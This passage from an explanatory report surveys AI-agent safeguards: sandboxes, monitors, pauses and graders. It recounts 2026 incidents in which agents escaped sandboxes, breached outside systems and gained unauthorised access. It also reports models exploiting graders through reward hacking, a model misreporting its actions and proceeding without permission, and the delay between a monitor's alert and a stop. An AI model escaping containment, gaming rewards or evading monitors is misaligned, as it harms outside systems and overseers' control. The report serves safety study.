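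That account describes prediction and optimisation, so it is a borderline case of reinforcement learning. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper from DeepMind and Google, is a clearer case. It reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live trials at two commercial sites, and lists constraint satisfaction as one of the main difficulties. Both documents come from the developers, and neither can show how common such limits are in factories, robots or cars in 2026.

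Language-model agents have begun to control equipment too. Anthropic has given some laboratories and manufacturers access to a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices. The specification is a plan for safe operation, and its release in preview is not yet evidence that the plan works.

### What developers disclose about 30 agents

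*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) systematically examined 30 widely used language-model agents as of 31 December 2025. Twelve are chat applications with tools, five operate a browser or a whole computer, and 13 automate work inside companies. To qualify, a product had to act with little supervision, be open to the public and be usable without programming. These criteria exclude software libraries and systems that companies use only internally.

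Seven researchers filled in 45 fields per product, and at least one other person reviewed each entry. They used only public information and did not test how the agents behaved. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

| Safeguard | Agents with public documentation, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
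| Detailed record of actions with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Limits on what the tools may do (consumer agents) | 8 |
| Defences against prompt injection (consumer agents) | 7 |
| "Watch mode" for critical actions | 5 |
| User approval for steps such as payments (browser agents) | 4 |
| User approval for file edits and commands (developer tools) | 3 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

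These counts are based on documents, so a product may have a sandbox that its developer never mentions. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. They also recorded only features of the agent itself, so if a company builds its agent on a rented model, the model's own classifiers do not count.

Documentation can also overstate protection, because a documented safeguard may work badly. Some company platforms let a customer stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole product, but not stop a single agent mid-task. Four products that act on their own have no documented stop option.

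Approval requirements also vary. ChatGPT Agent asks the user before a checkout, while Perplexity's Comet browser proceeds once the user has made a request. HubSpot Breeze, which lets businesses build agents for tasks such as sales and support, requires approval by default. However, its agents can run without approval when a change in the data triggers them, which is when a person is least likely to be watching.

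HubSpot's Breeze is also the clearest case of an open safety tool in a commercial product. Staufer and colleagues report that it uses PurpleLlama, Meta's collection of safety tools, as a protection layer. They do not say which part of PurpleLlama Breeze uses or how many attacks that part stops. An outside firm tested Breeze's security, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results.

For 15 of the 30 products, developers also refer to a safety framework, a document in which a company makes general promises about how it will manage serious risks. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of research chaired by Yoshua Bengio, counts 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Like the Index, it draws on published material and does not inspect the companies' systems. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of SaferAI, assessed 12 frameworks against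 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. Their method measures how much a company has promised in writing, but not whether its engineers keep those promises.

### Pauses after agents reached outside systems

In the summer of 2026, several agents acted on real systems outside their tests. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. UK AISI reported a further incident from its own testing on 4 August. OpenAI and Anthropic afterwards published more about their internal safeguards, and both stopped some of their work.

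| When in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or undid | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Training that had taught a model to exploit its graders | Three days of training undone |
| April | Anthropic | All changes to its production training environments | About a month |
| By mid-August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| By late August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks |
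| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |

Anthropic's first two stops came before the summer incidents, so it was not only reacting to publicity. OpenAI had also paused employees' access to a model built for long tasks after the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it restored limited access after adding new tests, monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and more user control.

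OpenAI also withheld a finished model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without permission. This is reasonably good evidence that safety tests can change a release decision. But OpenAI's chief executive called the decision part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model, so the company had commercial as well as safety reasons to withhold it.

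A pause is a safeguard only if developers use it to make improvements. During its April freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of its production training environments for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings, and returned them to use only after they were fixed. During its September pause, OpenAI had agents search for weaknesses in its defences, and they found several.

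### Sandboxes that leaked

Before the incidents it reported in July, Anthropic had relied largely on a single barrier, the configuration of the test environment. In those incidents, an outside partner's environment had internet access by mistake, although the instructions stated that the model had none. The models could therefore reach the internet without breaking out of the environment.

Anthropic now asks partners who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules:

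1. Run cyber evaluations in a hardened sandbox without internet access by default, and verify the settings each time.
2. Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
3. Confirm that the task has a solution, because a model that finds none may look for one outside the test.
4. State the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet".
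5. Monitor the run continuously, and end it if the model goes outside its scope.

The fourth rule addresses a weakness in the earlier tests. If a prompt includes the statement "You do not have internet access" but the connection is open by mistake, a model may conclude that the websites it sees are simulated. An instruction not to use the internet still applies even if the connection is open.

In OpenAI's July incident, agents used a previously unknown software vulnerability to leave a sealed sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for any program that runs model-written code, and network controls designed to prevent a single compromised component from opening a path to the internet.

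These changes did not prevent the September incident, in which a configuration error gave a model in training limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped connecting frontier model training to the live internet. Agents now practise on stored copies of web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, also describes sandboxes, virtual machines and barriers around the whole computing cluster that separate the model from the outside.

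OpenAI tested this design by having teams of its strongest models attack it. After the July incident, the company had kept some connections to services for purposes such as logging and authentication. The models found vulnerabilities in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* (2026). They also escaped virtual machines and found ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate.

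OpenAI repaired the faults and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026) reports that the company found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. Agents might still get online by harder routes, or by easy ones that the monitors would notice. The faults the agents found are good evidence that the tests were demanding, but other faults may remain.

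### Monitors that alert and monitors that block

OpenAI monitors its models with small classifiers that read a model's internal activity at every token. The classifiers pass suspicious cases to larger models, which examine the tool use, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of actions. In August, OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as its Sol model. By November, the monitoring also covered all internal uses with tools.

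The system is designed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, the staff on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps took the full time, an agent that acted every ten seconds could take another 360 actions. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that OpenAI later built a central stop control that halts further output from research models within 35 seconds of the command. This control does not shorten the time people take to decide whether to stop a model.

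Anthropic's new classifier for evaluations acts earlier, at the same point as the delivery robot's shield. If it detects an attempt to escape or an unexpected internet connection, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike the shield, it doesn't base its decisions on a calculated risk.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026) reports two results that OpenAI published on how quickly its monitors respond. In the first, OpenAI replayed the recorded July incident with the new system in place. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face in the original incident.

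The developers knew about the July incident when they built the system, which makes the replay a fairly easy test. The September incident is better evidence because the system was running live when it happened. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But this is one case, and an incident that the monitors missed would not appear in the record.

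Anthropic's earlier monitoring missed some incidents. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted that the first incident happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk evaluations live but usually reviewed only a sample of records afterwards.

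Anthropic writes that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment of this severity either. It has added tests for such misalignment, including a badly configured security exercise that, like ImpossibleBench's coding tasks, has no permitted solution.

A company can also have a safeguard without applying it everywhere. Anthropic introduced classifiers to guard against help with biological weapons in May 2025, but they did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's own risk report. A survey that recorded only whether Anthropic had such classifiers would have missed this gap.

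### Graders and what they may read

Both companies attribute part of the problem to the graders they use in training. Anthropic tested this by training a large model on 80 of its real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several public models.

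The experiment is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause wider misbehaviour, because comparing the trained model with the original isolates the effect of the training. It is weaker evidence about the July incidents, because the model trained on a concentrated set of faulty environments and another language model simulated the results of its commands. Anthropic presents the link to the incidents as a hypothesis.

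The companies also try to keep graders from reading the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it acts. If a grader takes off points whenever this text mentions deleting a test, the model could learn to stop deleting tests, or to delete them without mentioning it. In the second case, a monitor that reads the chain of thought would lose its best evidence of the deletion.

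Even so, both companies broke this rule by accident. Anthropic found that a fraction of its runs had trained on the chain of thought, and traced this to several configuration errors. OpenAI found that graders had seen the chain of thought in some of the training for recent models. It investigated the effects and argued that the training had not damaged its ability to monitor the models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) mostly agrees with the analysis. Outside criticism of this kind is useful, but it depends on the evidence the company includes in its written analysis.

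In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposed that companies should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. The goal is a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* (2026) lists some of the guidelines: graders should penalise attempts to exploit a task and should not see the chain of thought, developers should keep records that nobody can alter, and serious alerts should pause a run automatically. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration, so the guidelines show what it intends to do.

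### The idea and the library

A developer can adopt the idea behind a safeguard without using a particular library. For example, a hospital programmer who writes `if speed > 1.4: brake()` has adopted a hard limit without installing anything. OpenAI and Anthropic have clearly adopted sandboxes, monitors and blocking classifiers, but in their August posts neither company mentions cost budgets, shields, or any of the libraries that provide them.

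Even so, their systems include open-source software. OpenAI's agents found unknown vulnerabilities in open-source components of its research environment, including Brotli, a common data compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in their source code in February but had not released a new version. A project that depends on open-source software can therefore remain exposed after someone has written a fix.

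The best-documented adoption of safety tools is in testing. CAISI runs its evaluations in Inspect, and UK AISI has used Petri as well as its own framework. OpenAI has released data and code for measuring how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, and invites other companies to report the same measurements. In late September, Nvidia announced an open-source platform intended to keep agents inside their sandboxes. A tool's release does not show that it is in use, and evidence of that has to come from the people who run it.

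### Why budgets and shields are rare in these accounts

Four explanations are plausible, and the evidence supports them to different degrees.

The lack of models explains fairly well why developers don't use shields, because nobody can list every website, file and message that an office agent may meet. It doesn't explain the absence of cost budgets, which need only a number at each step. It also doesn't fully explain the absence of shields on industrial machines, since engineers often have models of those. For such machines, as in Google's cooling system, a hand-written limit may take less work and be easier to check.

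Lost performance is a weaker explanation than it seems. Constrained training can sacrifice a lot of reward, as it did in CRAX, but AI companies have accepted large burdens from other safeguards. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers, and says its new security standards have caused long delays. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These burdens slow a company down without making the finished model worse at its job, whereas a strict cost budget might make it worse. Developers may therefore object to the kind of burden a safeguard imposes more than to its size.

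The difficulty of defining costs probably matters more, because somebody has to judge whether an agent's command was authorised. A second model can learn to make such judgements, as in Safe RLHF, but it makes mistakes. A more awkward problem is that training on a monitor's score can teach a model to evade the monitor. Anthropic changed its classifier for training environments to avoid creating this incentive. Companies that already have a signal of unsafe behaviour may therefore have a good reason not to use it as a training cost. This explanation is an inference from how the two companies treat their monitors, as neither gives it as a reason for not using budgets.

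Weak maintenance explains why a company might avoid a particular library, such as Safety Gym. It does not explain why cost budgets are missing, because a competent team can write its own multiplier update in a few lines. TRL also has no separate input for cost, even though Hugging Face supports it. If upkeep were the main obstacle, TRL would be an obvious place to add a cost budget.

The gap may be smaller than it appears, because a company could train with a Lagrange multiplier without disclosing it, and the AI Agent Index would not show it. The available evidence can establish that developers use sandboxes and monitors, but it cannot rule out that they use budgets.

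### The evidence for each safeguard

The open tools in this table are examples. Unless the third column names the tool, the evidence concerns the idea alone.

| Safeguard | Open tool | Best evidence of use | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost budgets | OmniSafe, SafePO | Outside researchers have trained simulated agents with OmniSafe | Good for research; none found for products |
| Shields | TempestPy | Its developers' experiments in small grid worlds | Good for research; none found for products |
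| Hard limits | safe-control-gym, for testing them | Google's cooling system checked actions against two lists of limits | Detailed company statement, from 2018 |
| Sandboxes | OpenEnv, Inspect | Staufer and colleagues found documentation for 9 of 30 agents; OpenAI describes several layers in training | Survey of documents and company statements; incidents confirm that sandboxes were in use and failed |
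| Guard models | PurpleLlama | HubSpot Breeze uses PurpleLlama, according to Staufer and colleagues | Names the tool, but gives no results |
| Monitoring | OpenAI's code for evaluating monitors | METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal systems, as The Straits Times reports | Outside inspection; reviewers had not verified the repairs |
| Human approval | Usually part of the product | Staufer and colleagues describe approval steps in browser agents, developer tools and HubSpot Breeze | Survey of documents; nobody tested whether users notice dangerous requests |
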